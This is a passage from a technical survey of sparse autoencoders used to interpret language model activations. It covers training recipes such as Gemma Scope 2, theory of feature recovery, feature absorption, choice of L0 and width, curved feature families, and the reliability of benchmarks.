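Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025, combines several of the remedies. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 for all layers, and up to a million for the residual stream at four layers of each model. Each encoder direction starts parallel to its decoder direction, and the sparsity penalty rises gradually over the first 50,000 steps.

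To make L0 easier to choose, McDougall and colleagues replace the JumpReLU penalty with a quadratic one:

λ × (2/*L*) × (number of active latents − *L*)²

The penalty is zero at the target *L* and grows on either side, so *L* plays much the same role as *K* in TopK. A second penalty applies to latents that are active too often, and a strong version eliminated all latents active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. The autoencoders also use Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind credits in its announcement with detecting more useful concepts. However, the technical paper still lists as an open question whether this training prevents general latents from splitting into specialised ones.

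Since squared error ignores whether the network uses what the autoencoder rebuilds, McDougall and colleagues give a few of their autoencoders a short extra round of training. It minimises

(squared error + αβ × KL) / (1 + β)

where KL is the relative entropy between the language model's predictions with the original activations and with the reconstructions. The factor α rescales KL to the size of the squared error, so β sets the relative weight of the two.

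BatchTopK is common in research papers, though none of the five releases uses it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every autoencoder it trains, and *VFUSE* (2026) presents it, together with Matryoshka training, as background to its own method. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends the shared budget from the tokens of a batch to the layers of a network, but for transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input. It still uses Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss to revive dead latents.

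None of the five releases includes matching pursuit or archetypal dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less interested in new architectures than in using existing ones to trace how a model computes its answers and to debug its behaviour.

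## What theory and artificial data say about recovering true features

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, so researchers cannot check an autoencoder's latents against one. Theory can partly make up for this by establishing when a set of activation vectors determines the dictionary that produced it. Researchers can also choose features, generate artificial activation vectors from them, and test whether an autoencoder recovers those features.

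### Conditions for recovery

Suppose one already knows the dictionary and only needs the code. An activation vector is a sum of at most *K* atoms of length one, and μ is the largest dot product between two different atoms, ignoring its sign. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that no other code with so few atoms gives the same vector if

μ < 1/(2*K* − 1)

For *K* = 4, the guarantee requires that no two atoms have a dot product above 0.14. It covers the worst case and is very strict. Among 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, some pair will have a dot product of about 0.5, so the guarantee holds only for *K* = 1.

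Features are much easier to recover in typical cases. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, draw on compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. If *N* features share *M* dimensions and at most *K* are present at once, recovery is very likely to be possible when *M* exceeds roughly *K* log(*N*/*K*). For 256 features with eight present, this is about 28 dimensions. For a million features, it is 495 dimensions if 50 are present on a token and 921 if 100 are. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so recovery would be possible with 50 features present but not with 100. However, the formula leaves out a constant factor, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

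When the dictionary is unknown too, the codes also have to vary enough. The four points used earlier, (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2), contain every combination of two features. If the features always occurred together, only (0, 0) and (4, 2) would remain, and a single atom would rebuild both. If the second feature occurred only with the first, the data would be (0, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 2). The atoms (4, 0) and (0, 2) rebuild these points exactly, but so do (4, 0) and (4, 2), so the choice between the two dictionaries depends on the sparsity rule.

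All of this assumes that the network adds up its features. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a classifier trained to the best possible solution represents the variables behind its data linearly. One assumption is that there are as many variables as dimensions, but in superposition there are more variables than dimensions. They also present a small experiment in which an image model's vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of its vectors for separate pictures of each.

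### What a single pass can miss

The earlier example of three directions in a plane showed a one-pass encoder failing on a simple sum. The same problem arises in general if any two features can occur together at any strength. To return the correct weight every time, a latent's encoder direction must have a dot product of 1 with its own atom and 0 with all the others. A table of the dot products of all *N* encoder directions with all *N* atoms would then have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives it rank *N*. But the vectors have only *M* numbers each, which limits the rank to *M*. If there are more features than dimensions, no choice of encoder weights gives the right code for every input.

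Researchers call this shortfall the amortisation gap, because the autoencoder uses one network trained for all inputs instead of searching for each input's code separately. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the gap is above zero for this kind of encoder, even where compressed sensing guarantees that the correct code can be found.

The gap may still be small. If *K* active features of strength 1 point in random directions in *M* dimensions, the latent of an absent feature receives a stray value with a standard deviation of about √(*K*/*M*). With eight active features in 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.10, and a modest threshold removes nearly all the stray values. In 64 dimensions, it is 0.35. Klindt and colleagues report that encoders with an extra hidden layer recover codes better and yield more interpretable latents.

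### The shape each encoder assumes

The encoder also limits which sets of activation vectors a latent can pick out. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such a latent can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK latent is active where it ranks among the *K* largest, which is a set of wedges. This suits concepts that differ in direction and all need the same number of latents.

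In the earlier example of three groups of vectors around (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), a line can separate the last group from the others, but any half-plane that contains the middle group also contains at least one of its neighbours. If the groups are equally large, a latent active on the whole middle group has a precision of at most one half, so its F1 score (the F-measure that d'Aquin applied to map nodes) is at most 0.67. Hindupur and colleagues ran a similar test with clusters in two dimensions. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate and at most 0.5 on one that a line could not.

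Two latents together can do better than one. If one is active beyond (1.5, 1.5) and the other is active below (2.5, 2.5), only the middle group activates both. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, therefore treat sets of latents as candidates for matching a concept. This would complicate the usual practice of describing each latent separately.

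TopK failed on a different test, with five clusters that spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. It explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when *K* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and stayed above 80 per cent for nearly all of them. The comparison did not include BatchTopK, which can also vary the number of latents it uses.

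Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, whose encoder measures the squared distance from the input to each of a set of prototypes. It converts these distances into non-negative weights that add up to one, most of them zero. SpaDE had latents with a perfect F1 score for both kinds of cluster. It also had the best latents for ten classes of photographs in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. However, all the concepts in these tests were mutually exclusive, which favours prototypes.

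### Why absorption pays

The sparsity penalties explain the absorption seen earlier in the latents for female words and "Lily". Suppose a parent feature **p**, such as "animal", has a child feature **c**, such as "dog", which never occurs without it. If their directions are perpendicular unit vectors and both features have strength 1 when present, the activation vector for a dog is **p** + **c**.

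A dictionary with the atoms **p** and **c** rebuilds this vector with two weights of 1. A dictionary with **p** and the merged atom (**p** + **c**)/√2 needs only the merged atom, with a weight of √2. Both reconstructions are exact, so only the sparsity costs differ:

| Input | Atoms **p** and **c**: L1 cost | L0 | Atoms **p** and merged: L1 cost | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, not a dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
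| Dog | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

The merged dictionary's sparsity penalty is never higher, and it is lower on dogs. A ReLU encoder can also compute the merged dictionary's code in one pass. The encoder direction **p** − **c** gives 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs, so the latent that looks like "animal" never activates on dogs. The direction √2**c** gives 0 for other animals and 1.41 for dogs.

The L1 penalty rewards even a partial merger. Suppose the child's atom points along α**p** + **c**. The parent's weight on a dog falls to 1 − α, and the total weight is

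(1 − α) + √(1 + α²)

The L1 penalty falls steadily from 2 at α = 0 (the correct dictionary) to 1.62 at α = 0.5 and 1.41 at α = 1 (the merged dictionary), so training can move gradually from the first to the second. An L0 penalty falls only when the merger is complete. TopK has no penalty, but the merged atom frees one of the *K* places for another feature.

The merged dictionary reconstructs the child poorly when the child occurs alone. But with the L1 loss and λ = 0.1, it still has the lower loss as long as the child appears alone less than about a tenth of the time. Longer training would therefore not remove absorption.

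### First letters and hierarchies

Spelling is a convenient test in real models because the first letter of a word is always known and every word implies its first letter. *A is for Absorption* (2024) compares the latents of Gemma Scope autoencoders with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activation vectors with labels. Many latents seemed to track a first letter, but their precision and recall varied widely, and no autoencoder matched the probe. The results were cleanest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100. In one case study, a first-letter latent failed to activate on a word where it should have, while another latent carried the first-letter information and affected the model's answer. Adjusting the autoencoder settings helped only partly.

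Researchers measure absorption by selecting the latents that best predict a letter, then counting the words where the probe detects the letter but those latents miss it. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses this test and counts splitting separately, treating a letter as split if adding another latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. A split into one latent for capital S and one for small s would be harmless, since together they cover all the words, but absorption leaves gaps that are hard to predict from a latent's description.

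The Matryoshka autoencoder uses nested dictionaries to reduce feature absorption. Bussmann and colleagues tested it on artificial data arranged as a tree, where a child feature could occur only with its parent. Ordinary autoencoders absorbed parent features, and Matryoshka autoencoders did so less.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, examined six autoencoder designs on image models. They treated one latent as the parent of another if it was usually active whenever the other was, and then compared how strongly the two responded. Matryoshka training reduced outright absorption, but the parent still tended to respond weakly when the child responded strongly, which they call soft absorption. Values of α between 0 and 1 would produce this pattern.

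Of the six designs, only a Matryoshka version that nests the number of active latents, instead of the size of the dictionary, produced hierarchies with much below the second level. One hierarchy grouped swimming pools and billiard tables under one parent, apparently because the image model, CLIP, had learned from captions and both are called "pool".

H-SAE, which has a built-in hierarchy, activated child latents together with their parents, as intended, but many of the children were more general than their parents or had no clear meaning. The matching-pursuit autoencoder produced no hierarchy on CLIP because it rarely activates similar latents together. This method relies on latents being active at the same time, so it is hard to use it to judge the matching-pursuit autoencoder.

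### The wrong number of latents

Absorption can occur even when the autoencoder can use as many latents as there are features present. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when it has to use fewer or more. They generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 50 features, which had perpendicular directions and randomly correlated occurrences. The most common feature was present in about a third of the vectors and the rarest in 5 per cent, and each vector contained 11 features on average. They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with different values of L0.

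At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder recovered all 50 features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. The space had more than enough dimensions for all the features, so superposition cannot explain these failures.

A simple case shows where the mixing comes from when L0 is too low. Suppose features **a** and **b** both have strength 1, and the budget is so tight that only the latent for **b** may be active. Squared error is then lowest if the autoencoder's constant vector equals the average input without **b**, and if the atom equals the difference that the presence of **b** makes to the average:

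atom = **b** + (P(**a** when **b** is present) − P(**a** when **b** is absent)) **a**

If **a** occurs in 60 per cent of the inputs with **b** and 20 per cent of the others, the best atom is **b** + 0.4**a**. If the percentages are reversed, it is **b** − 0.4**a**. It equals **b** only if the two features are uncorrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found both positive and negative mixing in an experiment with five features. Even an autoencoder that started from the correct dictionary moved away from it when L0 was 1.8 instead of 2. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

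When L0 is too high, the autoencoder can use more latents than it needs, so many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors, and the squared error does not favour the correct one. Setting L0 too high was easier to undo than setting it too low. Training that began at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 ended with the correct features, but training that rose from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

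The experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of comparing autoencoders by reconstruction error at equal L0, because the correct dictionary did worse than the trained one. With both at an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, and an autoencoder with the 50 correct features had an error of 4.88.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which doesn't require knowing the true features. Directions that mix several features resemble each other when they share one, and in the artificial data the average was lowest at the true L0. The check mattered less for JumpReLU autoencoders, which reached an L0 near 11 across a wide range of penalties.

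### 3,500 fits without a recovery

Adding superposition makes the task much harder. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained basic autoencoders, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, to map which settings lead to recovery and which lead to merged atoms like the one for dogs. The data contained 256 random features in 64 dimensions, each present in one vector in 32 with a strength between 1 and 2. The features formed 128 pairs, and in a varying share of the pairs one feature could occur only with the other.

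Neither outcome occurred. A fit counted as recovering the features only if each feature had its own atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.95. None of the 200 controlled fits met this standard, and neither did any of the 3,300 faster fits, which covered all 165 combinations of settings. A third of the faster fits had only 128 latents and could not have succeeded. The controlled fits reconstructed the data almost perfectly, yet the atom closest to a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Training for twice as long made no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it. A larger dictionary helped somewhat, but even with 512 latents no setting matched more than 4.6 per cent of the features on average.

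In theory, the best dictionary for two nested features contains the parent and the merged atom. Plascencia notes that this result concerns the ideal code for each input, whereas an autoencoder must compute its code in one pass. A rough calculation suggests that this difference matters here. If the encoder used the true directions, the 248 features absent from a typical vector would receive stray values with a standard deviation of about 0.54. About eight of them would exceed 1, the smallest genuine strength, so a threshold at that level would let through about as many false features as real ones.

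The number of active latents may also help explain the results. Between 23 and 48 per cent of the latents were active on a typical vector, 10 to 28 times the share of true features that were active, although this count includes extremely weak activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that codes this dense lead to latents that mix features. The strongest penalty tested was λ = 0.01, which is small for features with strengths of 1 to 2, but a stronger one might not help, since alignment was already worse at 0.01 than at 0.003. Plascencia did not test TopK or BatchTopK on these data. The results therefore give reason for caution about one basic design in one crowded setting, but do not show how the autoencoders now in use would perform.

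### Curved families of features

The artificial features so far were single directions with varying strength, but some concepts vary in more complex ways. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activation vectors from Llama 3.1 8B for texts that differed only in one respect, such as the day of the week, a temperature or a colour. The vectors lay along curves and curved surfaces, known as manifolds, with similar values close together. Moving a vector step by step from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's answers smoothly, so the model appears to use this arrangement.

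A dictionary can represent a circle in several ways. Three atoms with non-negative weights can already reach every point of the plane. More atoms give no better reconstruction, but they lower the L1 cost, because each point then lies closer to some atom. For evenly spaced atoms and a circle of radius 1, the average total weight is:

| Atoms | Average total weight |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
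| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, each of which covered a shorter arc. They worry that a large autoencoder may use its latents to divide common curves ever more finely and miss rare features.

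In the table, with λ = 0.1, going from four atoms to eight reduces the loss by about 0.022 each time the circle appears. A latent for a new on/off feature of strength 1 reduces it by roughly 0.9 each time that feature appears. Four more latents therefore reduce the average loss more if they go to the circle than to four undiscovered features, provided each of those features is more than about 165 times rarer than the circle.

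Michaud and colleagues turn this into a scaling law. Suppose the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with *n* latents is proportional to *n*^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as

*N*^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, an autoencoder with ten times as many latents finds only 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a curved family and all the others were simple, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

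It is unclear whether real autoencoders behave like this, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. More encouragingly, Michaud and colleagues found that the autoencoders stopped subdividing the family early when the artificial points varied in distance from the origin as well as in angle.

Bhalla and colleagues examined whether the latents for a curved family form a recognisable group. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small fixed set of latents rebuilds the whole family. They prove that this happens if the reconstruction is good and the atoms satisfy μ < 1/(2*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of dimensions the family spans. The proof applies to an ideal solver, so it does not show that a trained encoder would achieve capture. The other clean possibility is tiling, in which each latent covers its own stretch of the curve.

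One experiment tested sparse autoencoders with 512 latents on artificial mixtures of known families in 128 dimensions. The autoencoders captured the families best when about four latents were active. With fewer, unrelated families shared latents, and with many more, several redundant latents responded to each point. In language models, the autoencoders mostly fell between the two clean solutions, dividing some stretches too finely and covering others several times.

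This could explain why repeated training runs yield different dictionaries, since a curve can be divided in many equally good ways. It would also mean that some latents make sense only as part of a group. Bhalla and colleagues look for such groups by finding latents that are active together, or exclude each other, more often than expected by chance. In the artificial data, this method recovered the original families even where the autoencoder had not captured them cleanly.

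### Neighbouring patches

An autoencoder's loss also treats every activation vector separately. Image models such as DINOv2 divide an image into square patches and produce a vector for each. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) points out that shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss is a sum over patches. In real images, a patch of grass usually has more grass next to it, but the loss doesn't reward using the same latents for both. An autoencoder may therefore use different latents for parts of the same lawn.

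Spatial-SAE splits each code into two parts. It estimates one from the neighbouring patches and uses the other for whatever remains. Extra terms in the loss encourage neighbours to be similar in the first part and to differ in the second. On artificial images with known features, it recovered the features better than ordinary autoencoders in about 96 per cent of comparisons. It always reconstructed the vectors less accurately than they did with TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU, but always more accurately with JumpReLU.

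On DINOv2, the best TopK latents for labelled objects and surfaces reached 65.4 per cent of a probe's F1 score, up from 57.5 per cent. Part of that gain may not reflect better features, because the labels cover connected regions, which smoother activation maps tend to fit better. Spatial-SAE also computes the first part of a patch's code without using the patch itself. Smoothing an ordinary autoencoder's activation maps after training would be a useful comparison.

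### What artificial data leave open

In an artificial dataset, the experimenter decides how many features there are, how often they occur, how they are correlated and whether they simply add up. None of this is known for a language model. An experiment with 50 features can show that a wrong L0 produces latents that mix features, but it cannot show which L0 is right for a real layer or whether one value suits all its latents.

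Failures on artificial data built from sums of fixed directions are therefore more informative than successes. An autoencoder that cannot recover the features in such data fails even when the assumptions that motivate it hold, whereas success shows only that it works under those assumptions. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) offers a benchmark whose features strictly follow the linear model, so a good score on it is not evidence that features in a real network do. The same caution applies to new designs such as SpaDE, which did well on separate clusters, and Spatial-SAE, which did well on features that extend over neighbouring patches, because each was tested on data with the structure it was designed for.

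### Surfaces and sums

A self-organising map assumes that activation vectors lie near a surface with as many dimensions as its grid, usually two. Some of the families that Bhalla and colleagues found fit this assumption well. Colour vectors, for example, lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. A map trained only on these vectors could plausibly arrange its nodes like a colour chart.

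When the data lie on a circle, a self-organising map with a ring of eight nodes can explain about 95 per cent of the variance if the neighbourhood radius shrinks to nearly zero by the end of training. An autoencoder can explain all of it with three latents, but each latent would respond to a large part of the circle, whereas the map's nodes would stand for short arcs that a person might name, such as "midweek".

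The map loses this advantage when several families contribute to the same vector, because it again needs a node for every combination. Three circles of eight arcs each require 512 nodes, compared with 24 atoms in an additive dictionary. Together, the circles also fill a three-dimensional shape, which a flat grid can cover only by folding. A map therefore suits a layer or a set of inputs in which one gradual property dominates, such as the signal-to-noise ratio in the radio receiver described earlier. An autoencoder is the better choice when on/off features combine freely.

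Curved families that are added to other features fall between these two cases. One could use an autoencoder to find the latents that belong to one family, rebuild the vectors from those latents alone, and train a small map on the result. The autoencoder would remove the other features, and the map would order the values of the remaining one. Helge Ritter and Teuvo Kohonen did something loosely similar in 1989. According to Klindt and colleagues, they compressed word co-occurrence statistics and then trained a self-organising map on the compressed vectors, which yielded meaningful groups of words.

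## Which settings change the result on real models

The true features of a real model are unknown, so researchers have to judge settings indirectly, by how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations, how well its latents match labelled concepts, and how closely separately trained autoencoders agree. A setting that improves one of these measures often makes another worse.

### Width and compute

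Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, using more latents means training for fewer steps. In April 2024, Anthropic varied both on the residual stream of a four-layer language model to find the combination with the lowest training loss for each amount of compute. With its new training method, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew to several million. The team cautioned that a lower loss is only loosely related to how useful the latents are, and that this relation may not hold at large scale.

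Two months later, Gao and colleagues published explicit formulas. For TopK autoencoders trained to convergence on GPT-4, with *n* latents of which *K* are active, they fitted

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *K* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *K* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *K*)

where the error is the share of variance that the reconstruction misses. The last term does not contain *n*, so it sets a floor that no width can get below. They suspect that the activations contain noise or other structure that a sparse dictionary cannot model. The formula gives these errors:

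| Active latents | 131,000 latents | 1 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| *K* = 128 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Increasing the number of latents, *n*, eightfold lowers the error less than increasing the number of active latents fourfold, and it takes far more computation. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as *n*^0.65, so training eight times as many latents takes about four times the data and 31 times the computation. Larger language models needed wider autoencoders to reach the same error.

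Even with the largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and a loss recovered of 98.2 per cent, GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

Later work gave reasons to doubt that a falling error means progress towards a complete list of features. Michaud and colleagues raised the possibility that extra latents go into dividing common curved families more finely. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and scored them on eight measures. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, wider dictionaries recovered more of the loss and had latents that were easier to describe. But absorption increased, and for most encoder types a fixed number of latents isolated a concept less cleanly.

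Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent of a small dictionary. Their wider autoencoders may also have been less fully trained, since every width was trained on the same amount of data. Gao and colleagues' estimates imply that an autoencoder sixteen times as wide needs five or six times as much data.

More specific latents are not necessarily more basic. Patrick Leask and colleagues used a second autoencoder to break down the latents of a first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They advise choosing the autoencoder width that suits the task.

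### L0 and the sparsity penalty

Anthropic also reported what different penalties do. These autoencoders had 131,072 latents and rebuilt the residual stream of the four-layer model:

| Penalty λ | L0 | Error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

The same penalty has different effects at different sites, even though the recipe scales all activations to a standard length. With λ = 5, L0 was 33 in this residual stream, 70 in an MLP layer of the same model and 39 in the MLP of a one-layer model. Anyone who reuses λ from another study should therefore check the resulting L0.

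The best L0 depends on the purpose. Karvonen and colleagues tested values from 20 to 1,000 and found that low values often made latents easier to describe, while high values improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. Values in between tended to score best on tests that match latents with labelled concepts. The team recommends 50 to 150 as a compromise.

A very high L0 can defeat the purpose of a sparse code. In GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers, Gao and colleagues found that latents predicted labelled concepts less well at an L0 of 512 than at moderate values. Many latents at 512 were also active on a large share of tokens. The differences are smaller within the usual range. On Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues saw little change in explained variance between an L0 of 80 and 160, although the higher value generally damaged the model's predictions less.

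None of these scores measures whether L0 matches the number of features present, so the right L0 for a given layer could be outside the recommended range.

### Encoder type

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven encoder types. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka autoencoders. The two worst were p-annealing, a ReLU design whose penalty changes gradually from L1 towards L0, and the ordinary ReLU autoencoder. At an L0 between 100 and 500, the first five were nearly equal.

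This ranking did not predict the rankings on other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders came fifth for reconstruction but led on five of the eight measures at the usual values of L0. P-annealing had less absorption than the Gated design, although it recovered less of the loss. The ordinary ReLU autoencoder was worst at recovering the loss but had the best single latents for labelled concepts when L0 exceeded 200.

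Matryoshka's five wins need a closer look, because not all the tests are reliable. They were:

- **Absorption:** whether general latents for first letters miss words that they should cover.
- **Sparse probing:** how well one or a few latents predict a labelled concept.
- **RAVEL:** whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.
- **Spurious correlation removal:** whether deleting latents for gender corrects a profession classifier that has learned to rely on gender.
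- **Targeted probe perturbation:** whether deleting the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and spares the others.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked all of these except absorption. Chanin scored one published autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. With 50 latents deleted, the average score on the perturbation test was 0.094, and two single scores would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. With 500 latents deleted, scores on both deletion tests got worse as training went on. On artificial data with known features, worse autoencoders got higher correlation-removal scores when many latents were deleted. Chanin concludes that neither test should be used to compare autoencoders.

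That leaves Matryoshka with three of its five wins. Sparse probing distinguishes autoencoders poorly because scores fall in a narrow range, and two single results with one latent must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Matryoshka's best-supported advantage is lower absorption, which its nested design was meant to achieve. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, Karvonen and colleagues saw no Matryoshka advantage in correlation removal, perhaps because that model represents professions and similar concepts only weakly.

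Small differences between designs are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants reliably, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best with each seed. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five was the most dependable test of usefulness, but it also separated variants of one design poorly.

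### Layer and site

He and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Reconstructions of attention outputs preserved the model's predictions least well. For the other two sites, the damage to predictions was small in layers 0 and 1, much larger in layers 2 to 4, and then declined gradually up to layer 27. He and colleagues suggest that layers 2 to 4 mix features more strongly, but they did not test this.

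A wider dictionary did not help everywhere, so width is worth checking separately at each site. On attention outputs, a dictionary with 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than one with 16,000 at the same L0. In layer 2, the wider dictionary also explained unusually little of the variance.

In Anthropic's four-layer model, an autoencoder also recovered more of the loss on the residual stream (96 per cent at an L0 of 82) than on an MLP (93 per cent at an L0 of 70). The comparison is inexact because the L0 values differ and damage at one site need not mean the same as damage at another. The choice of site should depend mainly on the research question, since an MLP autoencoder covers what one layer adds, while a residual-stream autoencoder covers everything accumulated so far.

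### Training text and context

An autoencoder can learn a feature only if its training text contains the feature often enough. To measure how much the text matters, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Depending on the pair of collections, 26 to 59 per cent of the latents learned from one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so often more than half of the dictionary did not carry over to new text. Even fewer principal components had a counterpart, at most 15 per cent and typically 1 per cent.

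The source of the text may also affect repeatability. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that autoencoders agree better across seeds when trained on text generated by the model being studied. The suggested explanation is that outside text can be partly unfamiliar to the model.

Passage length limits how much context the activation vectors can reflect. Gao and colleagues gave the language model 64 tokens at a time, so their vectors could not reflect anything further back, such as a topic introduced a page earlier. Other studies use passages of one or two thousand tokens, but they differ in too many other ways to show how much the longer context changes the latents.

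### Averaging over a conversational turn

With an L0 of 50, a 500-token reply has 25,000 active latents, far too many for a person to read. In June 2026, Anthropic tested an autoencoder that first averages the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn (one message from the user or the assistant). The whole reply then has only 50 active latents.

The team trained this version and an ordinary one on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a large set of real chats. In one example, the assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, whereas the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. The latents remained useful on turns 150 times longer than the average training turn.

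The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the two versions. Given only the active latents, it identified the right turn among ten candidates 74 per cent of the time with the averaged version and 95 per cent with the ordinary one. But in 77 per cent of cases it preferred the averaged latents as a complete description of a turn. Both results make sense because averaging preserves what runs through a turn and dilutes what appears on a single token. d'Aquin's averages over the words of a biography had the same weakness. The method suits searching long transcripts for broad behaviour, but it could miss a brief slip.

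### Initialisation, learning rate and training length

Most autoencoders start from random directions. In October 2025, Anthropic started them near real data instead. For each latent, the method draws an activation vector **x**, subtracts the mean **μ** of the drawn vectors and mixes the result with a random vector **r**:

**w** = 0.8(**x** − **μ**) + 0.2**r**

Both the encoder and decoder directions start at **w**. This initialisation lowered L0 by about 17 per cent and error by about 4 per cent in an autoencoder with 524,000 latents, trained on an early version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been pretrained. For an autoencoder that spans several layers, the reductions were only 1 and 2 per cent, respectively. The change adds almost no computation, but the team did not report whether it made the latents easier to interpret or more repeatable.

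The learning rate has to fall as the width grows. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training still converges is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of latents, so quadrupling *n* halves that rate. Training to convergence also needed about a quarter of the rate that gave the best result on a fixed budget. Published values are hard to transfer because recipes scale the activations differently. Anthropic suggested a default of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in 2024, and He and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴ in 2026.

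Many benchmark scores level off early in training. Karvonen and colleagues saved autoencoders with 16,000 latents at several points up to 500 million tokens and found that most of the improvement in these scores came in the first 50 million. They warn that small numerical gains after that point may hide large qualitative improvements, especially in wide dictionaries. For example, continued training can improve agreement between seeds.

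### Different seeds, different latents

The random seed, which determines an autoencoder's starting weights, affects which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order, with only the seed changed. The difference in learned features is evidence that the method does not simply discover the features in a layer, because the seed should then hardly matter.

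Latents come in no fixed order, so comparing two autoencoders requires matching their latents first. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one-to-one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. That threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but chance alone would not reach it. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given latent would typically have a similarity of about 0.16.

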